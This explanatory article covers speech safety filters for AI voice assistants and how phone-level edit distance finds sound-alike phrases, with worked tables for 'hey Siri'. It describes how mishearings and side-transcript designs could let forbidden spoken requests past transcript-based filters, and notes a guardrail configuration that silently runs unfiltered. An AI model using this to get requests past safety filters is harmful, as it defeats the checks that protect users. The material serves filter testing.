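# Searching for sound-alike phrases to test speech safety filters in AI assistants

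## What does a safety filter see when someone speaks to an AI assistant?

A speech safety filter is software that checks what a person says to a voice assistant and decides whether to block the request. Most of these filters take text as input, so another program first transcribes the speech. That program tends to confuse phrases that sound alike.

Phone-level edit distance measures how alike two phrases sound. It counts the speech sounds that must be changed, added or removed to turn one phrase into the other, and it can give some changes more weight than others. Researchers have used it to search for phrases that sound enough like a wake word, such as "Alexa", to make a smart speaker start recording by mistake. The same search might find spoken requests that a safety filter lets through because it received the wrong words. How many it could find depends on what the filter receives, which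 differs a good deal between assistants.

### From sounds to text

A phone is a single speech sound. English spelling is a bad guide to phones ("gh" is pronounced "f" in "tough" but is silent in "though"), so speech engineers write them in codes. ARPAbet, the usual code for American English, gives each phone one or two capital letters. "Siri", the name of Apple's assistant, has four phones: S, IH, R, IY. IH is the vowel in "sit" and IY is the vowel in "see". Replacing R with T gives S, IH, T, IY, or "city", so the two words differ by one phone even though their spellings share only one letter.

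A pronouncing dictionary lists words with the phone sequence of each. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, from Carnegie Mellon University, is commonly used for American English. Some words share a sequence, such as "night" and "knight" (both N, AY, T), and some have more than one, such as "lead". A program can convert a phrase to phones by looking up each word, without any recordings. However, the dictionary gives careful pronunciations of separate words, while people run words together and drop their final sounds when they speak.

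A speech recogniser (engineers say automatic speech recognition, or ASR) goes from a recording to words. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, outline the traditional design. The program first measures which frequencies are present in the sound from moment to moment. An acoustic model then works out which phones could have produced that pattern, and in what order. Finally a language model, in older systems a table of how often short runs of words occur, picks the likeliest text. In textbook form, the recogniser chooses the word sequence W with the highest value of

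P(sound | W) × P(W)

where the first factor is how probable this sound would be if the speaker had said W, and the second is how probable W is before anyone has heard anything.

The second factor can outweigh the sound. Suppose someone says "New York" and then mumbles a four-phone word that fits "Siri" twice as well as it fits "city". If "New York city" is a thousand times as common as "New York Siri", the recogniser favours "city" by 500 to 1, even when the speaker did say "Siri". (The numbers are invented, but the calculation is real.) Newer recognisers, as Wang and colleagues note, combine all these stages in one neural network. Nobody can then read off the two factors separately, but a network trained on ordinary speech still favours ordinary words. Developers can also deliberately steer a recogniser towards particular words. OpenAI's reference for live voice sessions describes a hint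 they can send to the transcription model, which is a list of keywords for some models and free text such as "expect words related to technology" for others.

A distance between phone sequences is relevant to the first factor but not the second, so two phrases at the same distance from a target can have very different chances of replacing it in a transcript.

### The text filter and its two errors

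Once speech has been converted to text, a filter can judge it with a word list or a trained classifier. With a word list, the simpler method, the filter blocks any text that contains a listed word or phrase. A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples and returns a score for the whole passage. Many products combine the two. Baidu's moderation service, according to Wang and colleagues, runs deep-learning models alongside a long list of prohibited terms.

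OpenAI's current moderation model is a good example of a classifier. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of the thirteen categories OpenAI describes, which include harassment, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. The model accepts text and images, but OpenAI states that it does not classify audio. Developers decide what to do with the scores, though OpenAI advises against treating them as automatic blocking decisions. OpenAI also warns that policies with fixed score thresholds may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model.

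Both kinds of filter make two errors. A miss is a forbidden request that the filter lets through, and over-blocking is when it stops an innocent one. Mishearing can cause either. Suppose a company does not want its assistant to discuss a competitor's product, so it puts "Siri" on its word list. If a customer asks "Is Siri any good?" and the recogniser writes "Is city any good?", the filter lets the question through. If another customer asks about a city and the recogniser writes "Siri", the filter blocks an ordinary question.

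Filters also block innocent requests, even when the text is correct. LiteLLM, a program that sits between a developer's application and an AI provider, includes the phrase "system update" in a sample word list in its documentation because people sometimes use those words to smuggle new instructions to a model. A question about when a phone's next system update is due would trigger the same rule. With a classifier, a stricter threshold catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more innocent ones. Microsoft lists "Legitimate content blocked by guardrail" as a known symptom in its troubleshooting advice and suggests that developers try other severity settings.

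### Three ways to connect the filter

The filter and the assistant need not receive the same thing.

| Arrangement | What the filter receives | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The recogniser's transcript | The same transcript |
| Speech-native assistant with a side transcript | A transcript made for the filter | The audio |
| Audio filter | The audio, sometimes with a transcript as well | Usually the audio |

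In a cascade, the recogniser transcribes the speech, the filter checks the transcript, a language model writes a reply to it, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Only the recogniser receives the sound. If it transcribes "Siri" as "city", the filter and the language model both receive "city", and the reply will probably be about cities. The transcript also omits tone of voice, hesitation and accent, which is one reason companies have been moving away from this design.

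A speech-native assistant has a model that takes in audio directly. A developer with a text filter can still use it, by making a transcript on the side. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* sets out the procedure for OpenAI's live voice service:

1. The speaker's audio goes to OpenAI unchanged.
2. OpenAI's service detects that the speaker has stopped, and Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the turn.
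3. LiteLLM intercepts the finished transcript and checks it against the word list. On connecting, it has already switched off automatic replies, so the assistant cannot answer before the check.
4. If the transcript is clean, LiteLLM asks for a reply. If it contains a listed phrase, LiteLLM cancels any reply under way and has the service speak a warning.

The filter checks its word list only against Whisper's text, while the model receives the recording. In the toy case, the filter would check "Is city any good?" while the assistant was quite possibly answering a question about Siri. According to the same documentation, only one of LiteLLM's own filters supports this mode. If a developer configures a different one, the program logs an error but starts anyway, and live sessions run with no filter.

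Audio and transcript are less separate than the table suggests. According to OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API*, the service drops some audio from the model's context when a transcript is available, to save space. In a long conversation, the assistant may therefore rely on the transcript for earlier turns and on audio for the latest one. A transcription error that didn't matter when the words were spoken could affect a reply later in the conversation.

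An audio filter examines the recording itself, with or without a transcript. One version uses a large model that accepts audio to judge the recording. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a system with two branches. The first, SoundGuard, checks the waveform for things a transcript would miss, such as a scream, a child's voice or an imitation of a celebrity. The second, ContentGuard, transcribes the speech and runs a text filter on the transcript. The system then combines the scores from both branches to decide whether to allow or block, under rules that can differ between, say, a voice chat and a voice-cloning service.

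So even this system, built to go beyond text-only filtering, relies on a transcript to judge what the words mean. SoundGuard targets voices and noises, so a misheard word in an ordinary adult voice would be left to ContentGuard, which works from text. Kang and colleagues also test how often an audio filter blocks innocent clips, using deliberately difficult examples such as sirens in films and sensitive words in lessons.

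The filter is only one layer of protection, because companies also train the assistant itself to refuse. A speech-native model can refuse based on the audio, regardless of what the side transcript contains. In 2024, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech to test GPT-4o, which avoided unsafe content in 93% of its replies to audio and 95% of its replies to text. The tests used clear synthetic voices reading prepared prompts, and OpenAI cautioned that these might not represent real users' speech.

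### What the providers describe

The plainest account of a side transcript in any provider's documents is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), now more than two years old. The *System Card* says that OpenAI ran its existing moderation model over a text transcription of both the incoming and outgoing audio, and blocked the reply if either contained potentially harmful language. GPT-4o took in audio directly, so this setup matches the second row of the table. OpenAI also had a classifier that worked on sound, but it only checked that the assistant was speaking in an approved voice, and cut the conversation off if the voice drifted. It did not judge what the user had asked for.

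OpenAI's documents from 2026 are vaguer and don't specify whether its safety checks use a transcript or the audio. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), published in May, mentions "active classifiers" that can halt live sessions. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), from July, covers the voice models that then became the default in ChatGPT. According to the card, the system checks inputs and outputs "as the conversation unfolds". If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI says the safeguards are designed to be on par with those for its text models, with some additions for voice.

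That omission is more interesting than it would have been in 2024 because GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it takes in and produces speech at the same time, without waiting for a turn to end. LiteLLM's procedure needs a finished turn because it checks the transcript produced when the turn ends. A filter for a full-duplex assistant has to work on fragments of text or sound, which give a recogniser less context for telling "Siri" from "city". The newer GPT-Live-1.1 has powered ChatGPT's voice mode for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October and became available to developers on 20 November, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026). It has its own system card, so the July description should not be assumed to apply to it.

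OpenAI's *음성 에이전트 구축*, the Korean edition of its guide to building voice agents, explains that the guardrails in its toolkit check a transcript of the agent's reply. They run while the user is receiving the reply and can cut it off partway. These guardrails don't examine the user's words, but they could still catch a request that slipped past an input filter if the reply revealed what the user had asked for.

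In its 2025 report on Nova Sonic, Amazon describes a speech-native model and contrasts it with "traditional speech applications built on cascaded systems". Amazon says that it employs "input and output moderation" to detect unsafe or malicious prompts, but does not say whether the moderation works on text or on sound. Nova Sonic's end-of-life date was 14 September 2026. Its successor, Nova 2 Sonic, is also a speech-to-speech model, and Amazon describes the family it belongs to as having "integrated safety measures".

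Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has published statements that seem to conflict. Its page on default safety policies excludes only Whisper and has a separate table for audio models, which lists filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity and above, in both prompts and completions. However, Microsoft's overview of its guardrails exempts "prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper". That phrase could mean only transcription models, or it could include every live voice model. Microsoft made the same exemption on a 2025 page and, in the next sentence, counted models in the live voice service as audio models, which supports the broader reading, but the default-policy table favours the narrower one. Microsoft does not say what the filter takes as input. Its default-policy page defines severity levels for text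 and images but not for sound, which suggests but does not confirm that the filter uses a transcript.

How Google filters speech to its own assistant is less clear. Kang and colleagues compared their system with Gemini 3, a Google model that they set up to judge audio clips, but Google may not use it that way. Wang and colleagues name Google, Baidu and Tencent among the large firms that have built audio moderation into their products. The firms have not published how those tools work, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from how the services accept requests and what results they return. They concluded that most of the services appear to transcribe the audio first and then moderate the text.

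## How does phone-level edit distance find phrases that sound alike?

A program that searches for sound-alikes needs to measure how different two phrases sound, and to do so quickly for many phrases. It can use edit distance, which, according to Navarro's *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, came from signal processing in the 1960s, when engineers wanted to recover messages corrupted by a noisy line. Biologists use edit distance to compare DNA sequences, and spelling checkers use it to suggest corrections. To find sound-alikes, the program compares phones instead of letters.

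### The cheapest set of edits

Phone-level edit distance measures how much a target phrase, such as a wake word, must change to become a candidate that might pass for it. The possible edits are substitutions (changed phones), deletions (dropped phones) and insertions (added phones). Each edit has a weight, and the distance is the lowest total weight that turns the target into the candidate. The definition specifies the lowest total because there is always more than one way to make the change. For example, a program can turn "Siri" into "city" by substituting T for R, by deleting R and inserting T, or by deleting all four phones and inserting four new ones.

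For a target of six phones and a candidate of eight, there are 40,081 ways to line the two up. Checking them one by one would mean repeating most of the work, since many of them pass through the same halfway points. As Jurafsky, in *Minimum Edit Distance*, points out, a program only has to remember the cheapest route to each of those points. This technique is dynamic programming, and it comes down to filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i phones of the target and the first j phones of the candidate. D(0, 0) is 0, and every other D(i, j) is the smallest of three sums:

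- D(i−1, j) + the cost of deleting the target's phone number i
- D(i, j−1) + the cost of inserting the candidate's phone number j
- D(i−1, j−1) + the cost of substituting the one phone for the other, or 0 if they are the same

These sums cover every case because an alignment can only end with an unpaired target phone, an unpaired candidate phone, or a pair. Along the table's top and left edges only one of the sums exists, so each entry there is a running total. The distance is in the bottom right corner.

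Comparing six phones with eight takes a table of 48 cells, each needing three additions and a comparison. To compute only the score, a program can keep one column and overwrite it as it goes. To find out which edits produced the score, it has to keep the whole table and trace the path back from the corner, and several paths may tie.

If every edit costs 1, this is the ordinary (Levenshtein) edit distance. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, adapted it to look for accidental triggers, the sounds that a smart speaker mistakes for its wake word. Their score is

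L = (sS + dD + iI) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, s, d and i are the costs of each, and N is the number of phones in the wake word. After trying many combinations against words that had really woken the devices, they settled on s = 1.46, d = 1.30 and i = 0.24. A missing phone therefore costs more than five times as much as an extra one. This fits their expectation that an utterance lacking some of the wake word's phones would hardly pass for it.

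Dividing by N matters when a developer wants one threshold for several targets. A single substitution in "Echo" (EH, K, OW) scores 0.33 before weighting, but in "hey Siri" it scores only 0.17, because it changes a smaller share of the phones. The division doesn't change the order of the candidates for any one target. Some researchers divide by the length of the longer phrase instead, which keeps unweighted scores between 0 and 1. Scores divided by N have no upper limit, because a long candidate can need more insertions than the target has phones.

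### "Hey Siri" by hand

"Hey Siri" has six phones (HH, EY, S, IH, R, IY). When Schönherr and colleagues played synthetic speech to Apple's speaker, "my cereal" activated it. That phrase has eight phones (M, AY, S, IH, R, IY, AH, L). The table below shows the full edit-distance calculation for the pair, using the published factors. The path with the lowest total distance is in bold.

| | start | M | AY | S | IH | R | IY | AH | L |
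|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | **0** | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| HH | 1.30 | **1.46** | 1.70 | 1.94 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.66 | 2.90 | 3.14 |
| EY | 2.60 | 2.76 | **2.92** | 3.16 | 3.40 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| S | 3.90 | 4.06 | 4.22 | **2.92** | 3.16 | 3.40 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 4.12 |
| IH | 5.20 | 5.36 | 5.52 | 4.22 | **2.92** | 3.16 | 3.40 | 3.64 | 3.88 |
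| R | 6.50 | 6.66 | 6.82 | 5.52 | 4.22 | **2.92** | 3.16 | 3.40 | 3.64 |
| IY | 7.80 | 7.96 | 8.12 | 6.82 | 5.52 | 4.22 | **2.92** | **3.16** | **3.40** |

A step down deletes a phone of "hey Siri", a step to the right inserts a phone of "my cereal", and a diagonal step substitutes one phone for the other. At the cell where HH meets M, arriving from above or from the left gives a total of 1.54, because both paths delete HH (1.30) and insert M (0.24). The diagonal step starts from 0 and adds 1.46, so substitution is lower by 0.08. If the penalty for a deletion were slightly lower, the program would never substitute and would always delete one phone and insert the other.

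The second substitution, AY for EY, brings the total to 2.92. The next four phones match and add nothing. The leftover AH and L add 0.24 each, bringing the total to 3.40, and dividing by six gives 0.57.

The same calculation for three other phrases gives this ranking:

| Candidate | Phones | Edits | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hey series | HH EY S IH R IY Z | 1 insertion | 0.17 | 0.04 |
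| hey seriously | HH EY S IH R IY AH S L IY | 4 insertions | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| hey sorry | HH EY S AA R IY | 1 substitution | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| my cereal | M AY S IH R IY AH L | 2 substitutions, 2 insertions | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Without weights, "hey sorry" is one edit away from "hey Siri" and "hey seriously" is four. The weights reverse that order, since four insertions add 0.96 to the distance and one substitution adds 1.46. This makes some sense for a device that is always listening, because "hey seriously" contains all the phones of "hey Siri" uninterrupted, while "hey sorry" changes one of them.

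The hand calculation simplifies the published method by giving every phone the same weight. Schönherr and colleagues fitted separate weights for individual phones along with the three factors, so swapping one vowel for another, for example, can add less to the distance than swapping a vowel for a consonant. They scaled the phone weights to average 1, which is the value the table above uses for every phone. The reversal is fairly sensitive to this simplification. If substituting AA for IH added less than about two-thirds as much as an average substitution, "hey sorry" would again be the closer of the two.

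Results from real devices don't show which of the two rankings is better either. Digital Trends' *Avoid saying these words near your smart speaker* describes an informal test in which "Hey, seriously", "Hey, series" and "Hey, sorry" each woke Siri. With "my cereal", all four phrases were triggers. That is encouraging for the general idea, but comparing the rankings would require many phrases, including many that failed to wake a device.

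Unequal edit weights also make the distance depend on which phrase is the target. Navarro notes that an edit distance is symmetric only if every edit has the same weight as its reverse. "Hey seriously" is 0.16 away from the target "hey Siri". If "hey seriously" is the target instead, "hey Siri" needs four deletions with a total weight of 5.20, which divided by ten phones gives a distance of 0.52. So a short target has many long phrases close to it, but the short phrases inside a long target are not close to that target.

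### Scanning the dictionary

A program can find candidates by computing the distance from the target to every word in a pronouncing dictionary. Schönherr and colleagues used a version of the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary with more than 130,000 words. If an average word has about seven phones, each comparison with "hey Siri" fills 6 × 7 = 42 cells, and searching the whole dictionary fills about 5.5 million cells. A modern computer does that in a fraction of a second.

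The dictionary marks each vowel with a digit for stress. The program should remove these digits, or it will treat a stressed and an unstressed AH as different phones. It should also try every listed pronunciation of a word and keep the lowest score. The older version of the dictionary included in NLTK, a programming toolkit, has 127,069 words, of which 6,830 have two pronunciations and 839 have three or more. Many of the extra pronunciations are fast-speech variants.

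How someone pronounces "a" can change a phrase's score. Schönherr and colleagues found that "a city", in ordinary recorded speech, had woken a smart speaker that listens for "hey Siri". If "a" is the weak vowel AH, as it usually is, the two phrases differ by a deletion and two substitutions, and the score is 0.70. If someone says "a" as EY, to rhyme with "day", it matches the vowel in "hey", and the score falls to 0.46.

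Other words have regional pronunciations. Dictionary.com's entry for *sorry* gives two American vowels, but both are one substitution away from "Siri", so the choice has no effect as long as all substitutions count equally. Names are a bigger problem because a developer may have to enter the phones for a brand or medicine by hand, and a wrong guess would shift every score. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU US English Dictionary* warns users to expect "a number of errors, omissions and inconsistencies" in the existing entries too.

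Homophones such as "cereal" and "serial" have an edit distance of zero because both are pronounced S, IH, R, IY, AH, L, as Sapling's *"Cereal" or "Serial"* confirms.

A program can save work by arranging the dictionary as a trie. A trie is a tree in which words with a common beginning share a branch and split where they first differ. Each new phone of a candidate adds one column to the table, and that column depends only on the target and on the column before it. So the program can compute the columns for a shared beginning once. "Series", "cereal", "serious" and "seriously" all start with S, IH, R, IY. Taken separately they need 5 + 6 + 6 + 8 = 25 columns, and in a trie they need ten. (A trie built on spelling would have put "cereal" on a different branch.)

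The trie also lets a program stop searching a branch early. Edit costs are never negative, so the lowest number in a column can't fall as the word gets longer. Once that number exceeds the search's limit, the program can skip every remaining word on the branch. With equal costs and a limit of two edits, for example, it can skip every word that starts with three phones found nowhere in the target.

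With the published factors, this shortcut helps very little. The top cell of each column stands for a candidate that has not yet begun to match, and its value grows by only 0.24 per phone. If the limit is a score of 0.6, or a total of 3.6, the top cell doesn't pass it until the sixteenth phone, and nearly all English words are shorter than that. Because insertions add so little to the total, a word can match poorly at the start and still finish within the limit. The program still saves work on shared beginnings, but it has to visit almost the entire tree.

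### Phrases that cross word boundaries

Speech has no spaces between words, so a phrase of several words can sound like a single word. Schönherr and colleagues found that "all acts of" triggers "Alexa", a match that a search of single words would have missed. The phones of "Alexa" are AH, L, EH, K, S, AH. The L matches "all", the K and S match "acts", and the last AH matches "of". Turning the phrase into "Alexa" also requires substituting two vowels and deleting the T and V, which gives a score of 0.57, the same as "my cereal". Many speakers drop the T in "acts", which would lower the score to 0.53.

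"Fresh parmesan", which woke the speaker set to "Amazon", is a more extreme case. In a common American pronunciation, "parmesan" ends in the same five phones as "Amazon" (M, AH, Z, AA, N). Turning "Amazon" into the full phrase takes one substitution and six insertions. The unweighted score is 1.17, a very poor match, but the published factors reduce it to 0.48.

Trying every combination of words soon gets out of hand. A dictionary of 130,000 words makes 16.9 billion pairs and more than two thousand trillion triples. These are the costs for the six-phone target "hey Siri", again assuming seven phones to a word:

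| Search | Cells to fill |
|---|---|
| Every single word | 5.5 million |
| Every two-word phrase | 1.4 trillion |
| Every three-word phrase | 280,000 trillion |
| Every word against every piece of the target | 19 million |

At a billion cells a second, the pairs would take about 24 minutes and the triples nearly nine years.

The last row is a way around this. In the table for "my cereal", "my" lined up with HH, EY at a cost of 2.92, and "cereal" lined up with S, IH, R, IY at a cost of 0.48. The phrase's distance is just the sum. The same is true of any phrase, because its words always line up with consecutive pieces of the target. A six-phone target has only 21 such pieces, counting every unbroken run of phones from one to six. A program can therefore score each word against each piece once, and then put together the cheapest words for every way of cutting up the target. (A word may also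 match nothing and count entirely as insertions, which needs no table.)

This method produces phrases nobody says. For example, "hay Syria" would be near the top of the list for "hey Siri", with a score of 0.04. Schönherr and colleagues instead took their phrases from transcripts of the CHiME recordings, 50 hours of dinner-party conversation in 20 homes. They scored the one-, two- and three-word sequences in the transcripts. For each wake word, they kept the 100 closest sequences of each length, 300 in all.

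Taking word pairs from a transcript is realistic and requires little computation. A transcript of half a million words contains fewer than half a million different pairs of neighbouring words, so scoring them all means computing at most 42 million cells. The search misses any phrase the guests didn't say. This is acceptable for accidental mishearing, because common phrases cause most accidents and speech recognisers are biased towards likely word sequences. A search for everything that could be misheard would need the larger list.

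Many phrases tie in these rankings when each kind of edit has a single weight and N is fixed. When a tie spanned the hundredth place, Schönherr and colleagues filled the remaining places at random. Giving each phone its own weights breaks up most ties.

### Finding a phrase in running speech

So far both phrases have had a clear beginning and end, but in a stream of speech the start of the phrase isn't marked. Keyword spotting means finding chosen words in such a stream without relying on a full transcript, and the table needs only a small change to do it. The program sets the whole top row to zero, so that a match can start at any point without counting the earlier phones as edits. It then reports a match wherever a value in the bottom row falls below the limit. Navarro credits this method to Sellers, who published it in 1980. University of Helsinki's *Approximate String Matching* explains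 that programs usually report where a match ends, because the calculation gives that position directly.

As a result, "hey seriously" now scores zero, because the program finds a perfect "hey Siri" in the first six phones and ignores the rest. "My cereal" drops from 0.57 to 0.43, because the final AH and L no longer add a penalty and treating "hey" as missing (two deletions, 2.60) now gives a lower total than turning it into "my" (two substitutions, 2.92). "Hey sorry" stays at 0.24. A smart speaker listens for its keyword continuously, so phones before or after the match should hardly affect it, but the formula compares whole phrases and has to count those phones as insertions. This may partly explain why the fitted insertion penalty came out so low.

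Keyword spotting takes little compute. People speak at roughly 12 phones a second, so searching for a six-phone target requires filling in about 72 cells of the edit-distance table for each second of speech. Searching an hour of audio for 1,000 targets of that length would require about 260 million cells.

False alarms are a bigger worry than computing time. If the dictionary's 39 phones occurred at random and equally often, a program that looked for a six-phone target and counted only substitutions would raise a false alarm about once in 360 hours with one substitution allowed, about once in four hours with two, and 14 times an hour with three. Real speech would cause more false alarms, because some phones and sequences are much more common than others. Navarro describes the same sharp rise in experiments with random text and much longer patterns. For patterns of several hundred symbols,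 the share of positions that match goes from almost none to almost all within five or six extra edits.

The limit can't be too strict either, because a program that turns sound into phones makes many mistakes. In *Context Dependent Phonetic String Edit Distance for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Droppo and Acero ran such a program on recordings from a Microsoft mobile search service, letting it output any sequence of phones, whether or not they formed words. When they aligned its output with the dictionary pronunciation of what people had said, 32% of the steps in the alignment were errors.

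In one of Droppo and Acero's examples, plain edit distance scores the wrong phrase as closer than the right one. When a customer said "Dragon Palace", the program's output was four edits away from the dictionary entry for "Dragon Palace". When another customer said "Dragon Place", the output was only two edits away from that same entry. Their explanation was that some edits, such as swapping one weak vowel for another, are common and harmless, whereas others rarely happen unless the speaker said something else.

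The errors also come in clusters. After one error, the chance of another rose from 32% to 54%, and a run of correct phones made the next one more likely to be correct. Edit distance ignores this and adds up the penalties for each edit. If errors were independent, a recogniser would get every phone in a six-phone word right about 10% of the time. With Droppo and Acero's figures for runs of correct phones, the chance is about 26%. A search that required a perfect match would still miss about three in four such words. Today's recognisers make fewer errors, but the reason for allowing some distance is the same.

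### Keeping the alternatives

A recogniser usually assigns probability to more than one phone for each sound. It may give AA a probability of 60% and IH 40% for the vowel after an S, and then output only AA. If the speaker said "Siri", the output becomes "sorry" and the correct vowel is lost. A phone lattice keeps both vowels. It is a network in which each link holds one possible phone and its score, and each path from left to right is one possible reading of the sound.

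A lattice with six positions and three options at each has only 18 links but contains 729 different phone sequences. A program doesn't need to list these, because the same recurrence works on the lattice. It fills one cell for each combination of a link and a target phone, here 18 × 6 = 108, and at each junction it keeps the route with the lowest edit distance. In the example it would find "Siri" with no edits, on a path that the recogniser scored as somewhat less likely. The final score can add a penalty for an unlikely path to the edit distance.

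A lattice that keeps many alternatives also produces more false alarms, because it contains many phone sequences that nobody said, and short targets will match some of them by chance. Developers usually prune the least likely links to reduce these false alarms, but the search then misses some of the phrases that the fuller lattice had caught.

Both of these methods need access to phones, but many developers have only the words that a commercial recogniser returns. Older recognisers could return only words from a fixed vocabulary. Droppo and Acero's word recogniser had a vocabulary of 65,000 words. If the name of a new medicine was not among them, the recogniser would return the nearest words that were, however clearly a patient said the name.

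A recogniser tends to transcribe a term missing from its vocabulary as similar-sounding words, which can serve as proxies when searching for the term. To find them, the developer works out the term's phones, runs the dictionary search over the recogniser's vocabulary, and keeps the closest words or short phrases. A match in the transcripts shows where someone may have said the term. If "Siri" were missing from the vocabulary, likely proxies would be "city", "sorry", "series" and "cereal". With a vocabulary of 65,000 words, the search computes about 2.7 million edit-distance cells, and it only has to run once for each new term.

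A common word such as "city" or "cereal" makes a poor proxy for "Siri", even if it sounds exactly right, because a search for it also returns all its ordinary uses. Checking the neighbouring words helps, since "Hey city, set a timer" is probably not about a city. A lattice of alternative words from the recogniser also helps, since "city" is better evidence of "Siri" when the alternatives around it sound like "Siri". Newer recognisers build words from smaller fragments and have no strict vocabulary. In principle they can write any name, but they are still more likely to write familiar ones.

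### Soundex and Metaphone

Clerks needed to find surnames that sounded alike but were spelled differently long before it was practical to compute millions of table cells. Soundex, which dates from around 1920, gives each name a four-character code. It keeps the first letter, drops the vowels along with H, W and Y, and replaces the remaining consonants with digits. Similar consonants share a digit, so B, F, P and V are all 1, and D and T are both 3. R is the only letter coded as 6. Soundex merges repeated digits into one and adds zeros to the end of codes that are too short. Two names match if their codes are identical.

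Metaphone, from 1990, follows English spelling more closely. It has rules for letters whose sound varies, such as C, which becomes S before E or I, and it doesn't cut the code off after four characters. It still drops every vowel except one at the start of a word.

| Word | Phones | Soundex | Metaphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | S IH R IY | S600 | SR |
| sorry | S AA R IY | S600 | SR |
| city | S IH T IY | C300 | ST |
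| cereal | S IH R IY AH L | C640 | SRL |
| serial | S IH R IY AH L | S640 | SRL |
| seriously | S IH R IY AH S L IY | S624 | SRSL |

Soundex gives "cereal" and "serial" different codes, although they sound the same, because they start with different letters. Metaphone gives them the same code. But both algorithms give "Siri" the same code as "sorry", "sir", "sour" and "sierra", because they ignore the vowels. Both also miss "city", which is only one phone from "Siri", the same distance as "sorry", because they only show whether two codes match, not how close the words are. They also encode each word separately, so a developer who wanted to match "all acts of" with "Alexa" would have to join the words first, and even then the extra consonants would give a different code.

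Merriam-Webster's *Words that Sound Similar to sorry* has a finer-grained list of 17 words, including "siri", "soggy", "starry" and "sarge". The last three have different consonants from "sorry", so matching on either code would have missed them.

The codes are faster to search. A program can compute them for the whole dictionary in advance and file the words by code, so finding all the matches for "Siri" takes one lookup instead of 5.5 million cell calculations. Some systems use a code like this to make a shortlist and then rank it by edit distance. For "Siri", such a shortlist would include "sorry" but leave out "city", so "city" would never be ranked.

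## Where do the weights come from?

The hand calculations for "hey Siri" gave every substitution a weight of 1.46, whichever phones were involved. That makes "zoo" (Z, UW) and "moo" (M, UW) equally close to "Sue" (S, UW), although "zoo" clearly sounds closer. S and Z are the same hiss, except that the vocal cords vibrate for Z, while M is hummed through the nose with the lips closed. A search with equal weights ranks both words the same, so phrases like "moo" displace better candidates.

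To do better, a program needs a weight for each pair of phones. The 39 phones of the CMU dictionary make 741 pairs, or 1,482 if turning A into B can have a different weight from turning B into A. Schönherr and colleagues estimated their weights with forced alignment, in which a speech recogniser fits known phones to a recording. Other researchers have based theirs on listeners' errors, recognisers' errors, descriptions of how people make each sound, or neural networks.

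### Counting what listeners mishear

Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, ran the classic experiment. Five women took turns at the microphone, reading nonsense syllables such as "pa" and "za" while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if they had to. Miller and Nicely added noise or removed part of the frequency range, and collected 4,000 responses in each of 17 conditions. They published the results as confusion matrices, which have a row for each sound spoken and a column for each sound heard. This one comes from a smaller run with six consonants, with the noise 12 decibels above the speech:

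| Spoken | P | T | K | B | D | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 117 | 58 | 115 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 316 |
| T | 74 | 101 | 103 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 296 |
| K | 105 | 109 | 153 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 384 |
| B | 13 | 9 | 10 | 217 | 45 | 26 | 320 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 47 | 200 | 117 | 376 |
| G | 3 | 11 | 8 | 45 | 147 | 94 | 308 |

Listeners rarely confused P, T and K with B, D and G, which are voiced, meaning the vocal cords vibrate. They heard D as G 117 times but as T only 4 times. In the main experiment, at the same noise level, they identified the consonant correctly 27% of the time and its voicing 90% of the time. They identified its place, meaning where in the mouth the speaker blocks the air, correctly 46% of the time, when guessing would have given 35%.

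The pattern of errors also depends on the sound channel. Miller and Nicely found that removing the high frequencies had much the same effect as adding noise, but removing the low frequencies scattered the errors almost at random.

### From counts to costs

The usual way to turn a confusion matrix into weights is

cost(A → B) = −ln P(heard B | said A)

For D heard as G, the probability is 117/376 = 0.31 and the cost is 1.17. For D heard as T, the probability is 0.011 and the cost is 4.54. The logarithm is there because edit distance adds up costs, whereas probabilities multiply. If errors on separate phones are independent, a listener in this noise would mishear "dodo" as "go-go" with probability 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%, leaving the vowels aside. The two costs add up to 2.33, which is the negative logarithm of that 10%. The cheapest path through the edit-distance table is then also the likeliest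 mishearing. (Droppo and Acero's clustered errors show that independence is only an approximation.)

A pair that never occurs in the data has a probability of zero and therefore an infinite weight. Adding a small count to every cell avoids this. A correctly heard phone strictly has a weight too. Listeners heard D as D with probability 0.53, which gives a weight of 0.63. Ordinary edit distance sets this weight to zero, so it ignores how hard some sounds are to hear. In this noise, for example, listeners wrote D for a spoken G more often than they wrote G.

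The same arithmetic works on a recogniser's errors, which are easier to collect. A developer runs recordings through the recogniser, aligns its output with what people said, and counts the errors. Loweimi, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* for several phone recognisers on a standard set of American recordings, sorting the phones into eight classes. Most misrecognised vowels were mistaken for other vowels. Plosives (such as P and T) and fricatives (such as S and F) often replaced each other. Recognisers that learned from raw sound had the same dominant confusions as one that received a conventional frequency analysis, and the pattern held in the more accurate versions.

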